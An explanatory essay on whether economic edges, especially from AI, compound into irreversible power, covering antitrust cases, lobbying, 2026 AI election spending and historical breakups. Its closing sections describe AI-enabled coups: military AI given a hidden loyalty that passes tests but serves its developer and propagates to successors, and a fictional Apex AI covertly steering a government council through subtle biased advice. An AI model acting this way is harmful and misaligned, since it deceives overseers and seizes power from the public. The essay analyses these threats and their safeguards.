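Another reply is that trade makes growth much easier but also makes a leader's partners richer. A party can grow much faster than its partners only while it is small. Tesla's revenue grew by an average of 50 percent a year for ten years, starting from a tiny share of the world's car sales. South Korea, Taiwan and the other "Asian Tigers" grew more slowly as their incomes approached those of developed countries.

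This reply assumes that both sides gain the same amount from trade. Suppose a country produces $10 trillion of the world's $100 trillion, and trade adds another $10 trillion, half for the country and half for everyone else. The country grows by 50 percent and the others by 5.6 percent. If the country produced half of the original total, both sides would grow by 10 percent. An even split therefore lets a leader approach half of world output but not pass it. Davidson thinks half is the point at which a leader could start to leave the others behind.

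If all growth comes from trade and the leader gets a constant fraction of the gains, its share of world output approaches that fraction. A country that starts with 10 percent of world output and gets 80 percent of the gains has 45 percent once the world economy has doubled, and 73 percent once it has grown tenfold.

Bargaining experiments give little reason to expect an even split of the gains. In Anthropic's Project Deal, the stronger model got better prices as both buyer and seller, although in other experiments a stronger model gained little or nothing. The number of sellers may matter more than their skill. Davidson points out that a single AI company could keep most of the gains from directing German factories, while competing companies might have to leave most of them to the factories' owners. He also notes that a century of trade has not given the United States most of the world's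 output.

### A simulation of two rival blocs

In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) ran thousands of simulations of this kind of competition, each covering 20 years. One bloc starts with a temporary advantage in AI quality, AI adoption and hardware. These advantages can reinforce one another, because a richer bloc can buy more hardware, run more AI and learn from using it.

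In about a fifth of the runs, the blocs tended back toward equality. In 39 to 62 percent, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, with the share depending on how long the initial advantage lasted and how quickly investment responded. A 100-fold gap requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

These percentages are not probabilities. They depend heavily on how fast a technology gap widens or closes by itself, which corresponds to r − d for a private AI lead. Sytsma drew this rate uniformly from −30 to +50 percent a year, and that choice made technology gaps self-reinforcing in about five-eighths of the runs. The top of the range assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra speed in software would survive copying, which Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services.

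Runs with self-reinforcing technology produced 96 percent of the 100-fold gaps. In nearly all the others, the follower could catch up on technology, but the leader pulled away by reinvesting its income in hardware. These gaps took longer to develop, and the follower could do more to prevent them. Sytsma tested a package of measures, such as limits on the leader's access to chips, that began once the leader was five times as rich as the follower. At medium strength, the package prevented about two-thirds of the 100-fold gaps that came from reinvestment, but only 6 percent of those that involved self-reinforcing technology.

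## How well do law and regulation interrupt the compounding?

Within a single country, courts and regulators can act long before a leader is a hundred times as rich as everyone else. They can ban a source of its advantage, stop it from using that advantage in a particular market, make it share what it has gathered, or break it up. In recent years they have been fairly willing to change how leaders behave but very reluctant to break them up.

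### Banning the source of an edge

In March 2019 France made it a crime to reuse the names of judges and court clerks to evaluate, analyze, compare or predict how they do their work. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban, partly because such profiles could help people choose a favorable court.

The ban stops companies from buying this kind of advantage but doesn't remove any they already have. An insurer whose lawyers appear before the same judge forty times a year knows her habits without software. A driver who sues the insurer once doesn't know the judge's habits and can no longer buy a report on them. The ban may therefore protect repeat players, though nobody seems to have measured its effect on who wins.

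American rules on rent-setting software address an advantage that many firms share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US government and several states sued the company for using competing landlords' private data, such as the rents their tenants had agreed to pay. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that such software cost tenants in the affected buildings an average of $70 a month in 2023. At that rate, a landlord with 1,000 apartments would gain $840,000 a year.

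In a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competing landlords' private data when it recommends rents, and to train its models only on private data at least a year old. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing. New York has gone further by barring landlords, since December 2025, from setting rents with software that pools several owners' data. A California law that took effect in January 2026 bars companies in every industry from using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade.

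These rules still allow a landlord to set rents with better software of its own. They target an advantage that landlords have over tenants, and that advantage makes landlords richer as a group without helping any one of them outgrow the others.

### India's order against Jane Street

In April 2024 Jane Street sued a rival, Millennium, over traders who had left and allegedly taken a valuable trading strategy with them. The case revealed that the strategy involved Indian options, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) began to look into it. In July 2025 SEBI barred Jane Street from the country's markets and ordered it to hand over about $565 million in allegedly illegal gains.

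SEBI's main example was a day in January 2024. By its account, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures in the morning, pushing up an index of Indian banks, while placing much larger options bets that the index would fall. It sold the shares and futures later that day, losing about $7 million on them but making almost $90 million on the options. If SEBI is right, the profit came from moving the price rather than predicting it.

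Jane Street deposited the money within two weeks, and SEBI lifted the ban that month. The deposit equaled about five days of the firm's 2025 trading revenue, so the order hardly affected its growth. The order may still have stopped the firm from using a profitable strategy.

The order was provisional, which let SEBI act before it had fully proved its case. Jane Street denies manipulation and argues that earlier reviews by the stock exchange and by SEBI itself had cleared it (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI says the firm is delaying the case by requesting an "absurd" amount of data (VCCircle, *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data*, 2026). On October 21, 2026, the appeal tribunal heard arguments on whether SEBI must hand over more records and put off its decision (Business Standard, *Jane Street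 appeal*, 2026). Fifteen months after the order, no court had decided whether Jane Street broke the law.

The order did not end this kind of trading either. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) describes two related Indian firms that, according to SEBI, used a similar method on smaller, less heavily traded stocks.

### Making Google share

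The Justice Department says in its October 2026 appeal brief that Google trained one part of its search ranking system on 13 months of user data, and that Microsoft would have needed more than 17 years to collect as much.

Judge Mehta, who had found Google's default contracts illegal, decided on remedies in September 2025 and entered a final judgment that December.

| What the government asked for | What the judge decided |
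|---|---|
| An end to exclusive default deals | Ordered; partners can change the default every year |
| Google's data for rivals | Partly ordered: one copy of some data from its index of the web, and some data on users' searches |
| Google's search results and text ads for rivals | Ordered for five years; in the first year, a rival can use Google's results for up to 40 percent of its searches, and for fewer later |
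| A ban on paying for defaults | Refused, though he may reconsider |
| Sale of the Chrome browser | Refused |

The ban on exclusive deals lasts six years and also covers Google's AI app, Gemini, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*. AI companies that plan to compete in search can get the data and results too.

The judge refused to order a sale of Chrome because he didn't think the illegal contracts had contributed enough to Google's dominance to justify it. He refused to ban payments for default placement because a ban might hurt the companies that receive them, such as Apple. He also thought AI companies had enough money to compete for defaults, but he acknowledged that partners would tend to stay with Google because it could pay more. The states that sued argue that Google therefore remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the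 fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reports.

Simulations by Allcott and colleagues suggest that sharing data will do far less than changing the default would. But a ban on payments might not change the default. Apple might keep Google because its users prefer it, and Google would then save what it pays Apple, which was $20 billion in 2022.

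Data may help newcomers more than it helps Bing, since the court found that even a small amount can noticeably improve a search engine with few users. But newcomers also need a way to reach users. Neeva, a search engine founded by a former Google executive, could answer 60 percent of searches from its own index. It closed within four years, partly because it couldn't get good placement on phones and browsers.

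Google appealed in January 2026. The government and the states appealed in February and are now seeking the payment ban but not the sale of Chrome. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that both sides wanted the appeals court to hear the case as early as December 9. They are still arguing about how to carry out the existing order, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

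### The advertising case and Europe's rules

In the advertising case, the government wanted Google to sell its ad exchange and ad server, according to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies*. On September 2, 2026, Judge Brinkema ordered changes to how Google runs these businesses but let it keep both. She called a sale "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*. Google is appealing. American enforcers have now failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up a large technology company, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

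The European Commission disagrees with Brinkema. It has said that only selling part of Google's services would fix the same conduct (Constantin, 2026, *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange*).

Europe also has a faster tool, the Digital Markets Act (DMA). This 2022 law gives the largest platforms a list of duties, and the Commission can enforce them without first proving that a platform harmed competition. In July 2026, six months after formal proceedings began, it ordered Google to start sharing anonymized search data with rivals by January 2027, according to The News International's *Google ordered to open search data to AI rivals under EU rules* (2026).

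The European terms are in some ways more generous than the American ones. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) explains that rivals, including AI chatbots, will get daily search records for five years at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90 percent of the distinct searches, which would have taken out most of the rare ones, where its lead in data is greatest. According to AP's *EU forces Google to share search data and open Android* (2026), Google objects that unfamiliar companies would receive Europeans' private searches without adequate anonymization. Rare searches are the most useful to rivals, but they are also the most likely to identify someone, which makes them the hardest to share safely.

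Six months understates the delay, because Google's duty to share the data had applied since March 2024 and the Commission first proposed the law in December 2020. Rivals will have waited six years for the data. The Commission took longer to decide another case. In March 2024 it began to investigate whether Google favors its own services in search results, and the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) of July 23 concluded that Google does.

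### Breaking up the leader

Standard Oil had less than 10 percent of American oil refining when John D. Rockefeller founded it in 1870, and about 90 percent ten years later. The government sued in 1906, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order that split the company into 34 parts. By then its share had fallen to about two-thirds, because new oil fields had opened and new companies such as Gulf and Texaco had grown around them.

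The owners of Standard Oil grew richer after the break-up, because they received shares in every successor company and most of those shares roughly doubled in value within a year or so. At first the companies mostly stayed in their own regions instead of competing with each other. Innovation is a better argument for the break-up. Daniel Yergin's history of oil, *The Prize* (1991), describes how the chemist William Burton found a way to get about twice as much gasoline from a barrel of oil. Standard's head office refused to pay for the equipment, but the newly independent Indiana company built it. This is only one example, and the head office might have changed its mind as more people bought cars.

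Economists have better evidence about AT&T, which once ran most of the American telephone system. The government sued it in 1949, and under a 1956 settlement AT&T kept its businesses but had to let other companies use nearly 8,000 existing patents for free. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) estimates that this increased later inventions based on those patents by 17 percent, mostly because of young and small companies. The paper finds no such increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T still controlled the market. Google's rivals may have the same problem if they get its data but not its default positions.

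The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and ten years later AT&T gave up its local telephone companies. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) estimates that American patenting in telecommunications then rose by about a fifth, driven by companies outside the Bell System. AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by 1996. Long-distance prices also fell, though partly because regulators had cut the fees that long-distance companies paid to local ones.

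A break-up lasts only as long as regulators are willing to block mergers. Exxon and Mobil, two of Standard Oil's successors, merged in 1999. One of the local telephone companies split off from AT&T bought it in 2005 and took its name. Neither merged company regained the dominance of the original.

### How long a remedy takes

| Leader | Time to reach dominance | From dominance to complaint | From complaint to remedy |
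|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil | 10 years (1870–1880) | 26 years | 4½ years (1906–1911) |
| Google in search | About 11 years (1998–2009) | 11 years | 5 years (2020–2025), under appeal |
| Google's ad server | At most 10 years (2008–2018) | About 5 years | 3½ years (2023–2026), under appeal |

The years of dominance are approximate. Google had 80 percent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 percent by 2020, but may have been dominant earlier. Most of the delay came before anyone sued, and in each case the court proceedings took less time than the leader had needed to become dominant.

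How much it matters that a case takes five years depends on how much faster the leader is growing than its rivals. A firm that has 10 percent of a market when the case begins will have 11 percent when it ends if it grows 2 percentage points a year faster than the rest, and 15 percent if it grows 10 points faster. A 50-point gap, compounded continuously, multiplies the firm's size relative to the rest by about 1.65 each year and would give it 58 percent. Courts are fast enough for the growth-rate gaps that most successful firms have had, but not for those some people expect from AI. A private lead in AI research that grew by 5 percent a month would be nearly twenty times as large after five years.

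The AI leads that outsiders can measure have not grown like that. Rivals have usually matched a public model within months, so a court might order a remedy for a lead that no longer exists. In the Google search case, the two sides finished gathering evidence in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Judge Mehta later had to extend his remedies to AI products that had hardly featured in the original complaint.

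Regulators can save time by acting before a full trial, as SEBI did, or by writing duties in advance, as the EU did. Both approaches make mistakes more likely. If the tribunal sides with Jane Street, SEBI will have barred a firm from the market over trading that was legal. A list of duties written in 2022 can miss whatever gives a company its advantage in 2027.

### Can rules protect the leader?

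Complying with a rule often costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a company with $10 million in revenue spends 10 percent of its revenue on it, while a company with $10 billion spends 0.01 percent. A rule meant to restrain a leading firm could therefore increase its advantage over smaller competitors.

The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, is the best-studied example. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that a week after the law took effect, websites were using 15 percent fewer outside technology providers, such as advertising and analytics companies. Concentration among those providers rose by 17 percent, and Google gained relative to smaller providers. The number of providers per site had recovered by the end of the year. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*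 (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a more lasting effect. About a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared, and the number of new apps fell by half.

This is strong evidence against expensive rules that apply to everyone. It is much weaker evidence against the DMA, which covers only companies with tens of millions of European users and either €7.5 billion in annual European revenue or a market value of €75 billion. It is also weaker evidence against a simple ban, such as the French one, which costs little to obey. Data sharing falls in between, because rivals have to meet security and privacy standards before they can receive Google's data.

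### Should the law leave small edges alone?

Google argues that it competed well, and told the appeals court that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). It says Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it gave their users the best experience and earned them the most money. The Washington Legal Foundation, which supports Google's appeal, argues in *United States v. Google LLC* (2026) that Judge Mehta had no evidence that forced sharing would remedy any specific violation.

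Good evidence supports leaving ordinary edges alone. Most trading edges shrink without regulation, and few firms stay at the top of their industry for long. The government's case against IBM shows how intervention can go wrong. The government sued the computer maker in 1969 and dropped the case as "without merit" in 1982, by which time smaller computers had begun to erode IBM's position. But the case may have done some good, since IBM started selling software separately in 1969, partly because of the legal pressure, which gave independent software companies a chance.

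The Justice Department objects only to what Google did to stay dominant, and the trial court agreed. This limit is sensible because a regulator who tried to police 1 percent advantages could rarely tell them from luck and would discourage firms from improving. But it means the law usually applies only once a leader is already large enough to shut others out.

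## When does economic dominance become power that cannot be undone?

A company that is large enough to shut out its rivals may also be able to influence the people who write and enforce the law. In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm*, Luigi Zingales (2017) calls this danger a "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that came to rule Florence. The company uses its money to gain political power, then uses that power to make more money.

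### How money and influence feed each other

Zingales points out that many advantages start out as temporary. The video-rental chain Blockbuster turned a simple idea, a bright shop where families felt comfortable, into a network of stores that rivals found hard to match. Then people began to rent films over the internet. If Blockbuster had persuaded legislators to restrict online rentals, it could have kept its profits without improving its shops, and used some of them to defend the restriction.

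Market power gives a company more means and more reason to influence officials. Officials are more likely to believe a hint about a future job if they expect the company to still exist in ten years. A dominant company also has more to lose from a hostile government. Zingales recounts how Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin pressed fellow Democrats to change a law that stood in the way of Citigroup's merger with an insurer. Rubin left office in July 1999 and joined Citigroup that October at $15 million a year. The timing doesn't prove that anyone made a bargain, but there is rarely stronger evidence of this kind of influence.

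How far the cycle can go depends on conditions outside the market. Zingales asks whether political power comes from elections or from control of the army, whether the media are independent of both big companies and the government, and whether prosecutors and judges are independent. Campaign finance rules and the public's attitude to business also matter.

Influence usually protects an advantage rather than making it compound. A tariff worth $50 million a year to a company is an additive payoff, because this year's tariff doesn't make next year's any larger. But lobbying can keep rivals out, which slows the decay of the company's edge and gives its other gains longer to build up. Even this protection can end. Zingales suspected that Disney's influence was why Congress kept extending copyright whenever Mickey Mouse's was close to expiring. Congress did not extend it again, and the first Mickey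 Mouse films lost their protection in 2024.

### Lobbying after mergers

In *Political Power and Market Power*, Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024) tested whether companies seek more political influence when they gain market power. Suppose a tariff on foreign bricks would let two domestic brickmakers charge more. Competition between them would push prices down and pass some of the gain on to builders. If they merged, the new company would keep more of the gain, so it would have more reason to lobby for the tariff.

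The study covers American mergers from 1999 to 2017. It compares the merging companies' combined lobbying spending before and after the merger, so adding two budgets could not produce an increase. After the average merger, the companies spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every six months, a rise of about 15 to 35 percent. The increase was larger for big companies and for companies in the same industry. Campaign contributions rose by only $4,000 to $10,000, and this rise was not statistically significant in every test.

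Companies don't merge at random, and something else might have caused both the merger and the lobbying, so the researchers also used nationwide waves of mergers, which affected some companies more than others. They got similar results. They also found little sign that companies had increased their lobbying beforehand to get the merger approved. However, they cite a 2023 study by McCarty and Shahshahani that found no strong link between the concentration of an industry and the concentration of its lobbying.

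Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, which discusses an earlier version of the merger study, adds that much lobbying goes unreported and that spending may not reflect real influence. By Zingales's figures, Google spent $16 million on lobbying in 2014, or 0.02 percent of its revenue, but that small share doesn't show that it had almost no influence in Washington.

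The merger study is good evidence that market power leads companies to seek political power, but it doesn't measure whether they get it. Faccio and McConnell find that political connections help firms stay among their country's largest, which is better evidence on that point. Connections offered little protection where foreign competitors could enter, so openness to foreign competition can break the cycle even when domestic politicians don't want it broken.

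### AI money in the 2026 elections

The AI industry tried to influence the American congressional elections of November 2026 much more openly. It mainly used super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on an election but may not give money to candidates. According to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026), AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

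Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, together gave another $25 million. Its opponent, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

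| Contest | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic primary, New York's 12th District | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| Senate, South Carolina | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| House, Montana's 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| House, Florida's 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
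| Senate, Nebraska | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |

Bores had co-written New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent money to defeat him and he lost, but the group did not get a friendlier representative. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety and said he would not take his cues from either camp, as Fortune (2026) reported.

AI money may have become a liability in South Carolina. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and that voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which more than three quarters of Americans had fears about the growth of AI. In October, OpenAI's chief executive,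 Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

A super PAC can report a high win rate by backing candidates who would have won anyway, much as a company can win most of its trials by settling the cases it expects to lose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were favorites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. An earlier article, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), counted crypto and AI super PACs together and found that the side they backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

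Republicans did badly across the country, so a backlash against AI money probably explains only part of these losses. The sums were also small for the industry behind them. The trading firm Jane Street took in $79 million in about half a trading day in 2025. But larger sums failed too. Gioino (2026), in *'This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics'*, reports that billionaires spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that day's races and lost, although a proposed wealth tax in California was trailing.

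Elections are probably the hardest place to buy influence, because opponents can tell voters who is paying, while few people follow the drafting of technical rules on data centers or model testing. The results are strong evidence that voters could still defeat an unpopular industry's candidates in 2026, but much weaker evidence that the industry lacks influence between elections.

### What has undone dominance in the past

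Dominant companies and families have lost power in many ways, most of which relied on somebody whom the leader needed or could not control.

| What intervened | Example | Why it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Rival elites | British merchants pressed Parliament to open the East India Company's trade with India in 1813 | They had money and allies in Parliament |
| Voters | American reformers banned corporate gifts to federal candidates in 1907 and split up large banks in 1933 | Elections could change who governed |
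| Organized labor | Workers occupied General Motors plants for 44 days in 1936–37 and won recognition for their union | The company could not build cars without them |
| New technology | Online film rental ended Blockbuster's dominance | Newcomers were free to use it |
| War | The American-led occupation broke up Japan's family conglomerates after 1945 | Japan had lost to a stronger army |
| State seizure | Russia jailed the main owner of the oil company Yukos in 2003 and took its assets for unpaid taxes | Police and judges obeyed the state, not the owner |

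The East India Company is Zingales's most extreme example of the cycle. It began in 1600 with a 15-year monopoly on English trade with Asia. When Parliament chartered a competitor, some of the company's shareholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger. The company then lent the Treasury £3.2 million, and the government renewed the monopoly. The company kept the monopoly through further lobbying and bribes until 1813 for most goods and 1833 for tea.

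The East India Company began as a trading company, but from 1764 it in effect ruled Bengal. It raised its land tax there after a drought began in 1769. By Zingales's account, more than 10 million people died in the famine that followed.

The British state took control of the East India Company in stages. The company nearly went bankrupt in 1772 and needed a government loan, which gave Parliament an opening to regulate it the next year. In 1784 Parliament put the company's Indian policy under a government board. In 1857 many of the company's Indian soldiers rebelled. British forces crushed the rebellion, and in 1858 Parliament transferred the company's territories and army to the Crown. For more than two centuries the company had been able to buy political protection, but it still depended on a state that could refuse to lend it money and on soldiers who could rebel.

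The company's shareholders lost that power, but Indians did not get it back and remained under British rule until 1947. Similarly, the fall of Yukos's owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, who had been Russia's richest man, left the president with fewer rivals. The research institute AIER criticizes Zingales for overlooking governments that take control of companies. This is a little unfair, since he warns that an overly strong state will seize what firms own, but the danger is real because a state that can take away any private fortune may itself gain power that nobody can undo.

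### Ruling without workers

General Motors had to bargain because it needed its workers. If machines could do all the work, a strike would cost the owners nothing. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar extends this argument to governments. Happy and healthy citizens pay more taxes, so even a selfish government has some reason to look after them. It would have much less reason if AI companies provided most of its revenue.

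A rich source of revenue that needs few workers doesn't destroy democracy by itself. Norway has earned a great deal from oil since the 1970s and has remained a democracy, probably because it already had free elections and independent courts. Saudi Arabia had neither when its oil wealth arrived, and its royal family still rules. Norway's example only partly applies to a fully automated state, though, because Norway still needs people to staff its hospitals and serve in its army.

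### Soldiers who never refuse

Most coups need many people to cooperate, or at least to stand aside. Suppose a coup needs 1,000 soldiers, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that none of them refuses is about 1 in 23,000. Now suppose 1,000 machines run copies of one AI model, which has a 1 percent chance of refusing. The copies will probably all make the same choice, so the chance that none refuses is about 99 percent.

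Human soldiers also influence each other, so the first figure is too optimistic. Hadshar notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading other forces not to intervene. Still, a plotter who needs only machines has far fewer people to persuade.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways to get such a force. A head of state could have military AI systems built to obey him personally rather than the law. A developer could give the systems a secret loyalty, so that they behaved normally in tests but served the developer in a crisis. If those systems helped to build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan a coup or hack other people's weapons.

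Copying can also help the defenders. If a developer reliably trains one model to refuse illegal orders, every machine that runs it will refuse them. An army could also buy models from several suppliers, so that a hidden loyalty in one would not affect all its weapons, and let outside auditors test each model. A plotter would also have to trust the AI, and someone who suspects that a model might pursue its own goals has a good reason not to give it control of an army.

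These safeguards make a coup much harder only if governments adopt them before they automate their forces. A country that fears losing a war may skip the audits, and even a careful audit could miss a secret loyalty. Coups in mature democracies have been extremely rare, but those democracies all had human soldiers, so their record is weaker evidence that a democracy with an automated army would be safe from a coup.

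### Institutions that do not age

The Medici bank failed in 1494, and Florence expelled the family the same year. They later returned with the help of foreign troops and ruled until 1737, when the last Medici grand duke died without an heir. An AI system would not need an heir to stay in power.

In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals exactly and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human successors may reinterpret a founder's wishes, but a computer can store a detailed record of them, with copies in many places so that a damaged one can be restored from the others.

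For example, suppose each copy has a 1 percent chance of becoming corrupted each year. A single copy would last about 100 years on average. If there were five independent copies, and each year any copy that differed was reset to match the majority, a majority would become corrupted only about once in 100,000 years.

The five copies must fail independently, though. A design fault or a hacker might corrupt all of them at once. Even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of this would cut the average life of the system to about 1,000 years, and adding more copies would hardly help.

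An exact record of a founder's orders may also not settle what the system should do. A founder in 2040 might order it to "protect the nation" and leave no instructions about people who settle on Mars or merge their minds with machines. The system would have to interpret the order, as judges interpret old constitutions. It could consult a simulation of the founder, if anyone could build one, but the simulation's answers might change as it learned more.

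Lock-in also requires that no outsider can destroy the institution, since even a regime with perfect records can lose a war. Hadshar therefore considers power hardest to reverse if a single country or group dominates the world. The argument for lock-in covers how such a group could keep its power, but not how likely anyone is to gain it.

### Gradual growth or sudden seizure

A small economic edge seems unlikely to lead to power that cannot be undone. *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three routes to a coup, and none requires such an edge. A trading firm that is right on 51 percent of its bets can make its owners billionaires, but it has no soldiers and depends on courts to enforce its contracts.

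Even the East India Company needed an army, as well as successful trade, to become a government. It traded for about 150 years before it controlled much territory, and it gained power over Bengal by winning battles in 1757 and 1764. Its economic success mattered only because it could use its profits to help pay for the army. A modern state would try to stop a company from raising an army of that size.

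An edge in AI research is more dangerous than an edge in buying steel or trading shares, because the resulting AI could also run weapons and advise governments. If a company's lead compounded for long enough, the company might outgrow its rivals, or a government might come to depend on it before it was especially large.

Hadshar illustrates this second possibility with an invented company, Apex AI, which starts only months ahead of its competitors. The US government, which fears China, then merges all American AI projects under one council, and Apex gets three of the nine seats. Apex's AI systems also draft most of the council's proposals and evaluate its options. The company gets its way through "thousands of subtle nudges", without openly seizing power.

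In this story, the slight advantages from many small nudges add up to political control. Apex wins by biasing decisions that other people think they are making themselves, rather than by making better decisions than its rivals. A council that got independent advice from a second supplier might notice the bias, unless that supplier's models were too weak to detect it, as they are in Hadshar's scenario.

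Voters, courts and tax authorities usually work slowly. They can act over years against a company that is gradually outgrowing its rivals, but they may have only hours to stop a coup, so safeguards against one must already be in place. Badly designed safeguards can make matters worse. Hadshar warns that government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so. For example, a law that gave one minister control over every military AI model would prevent companies from controlling those models but give the minister the means to take over the country.
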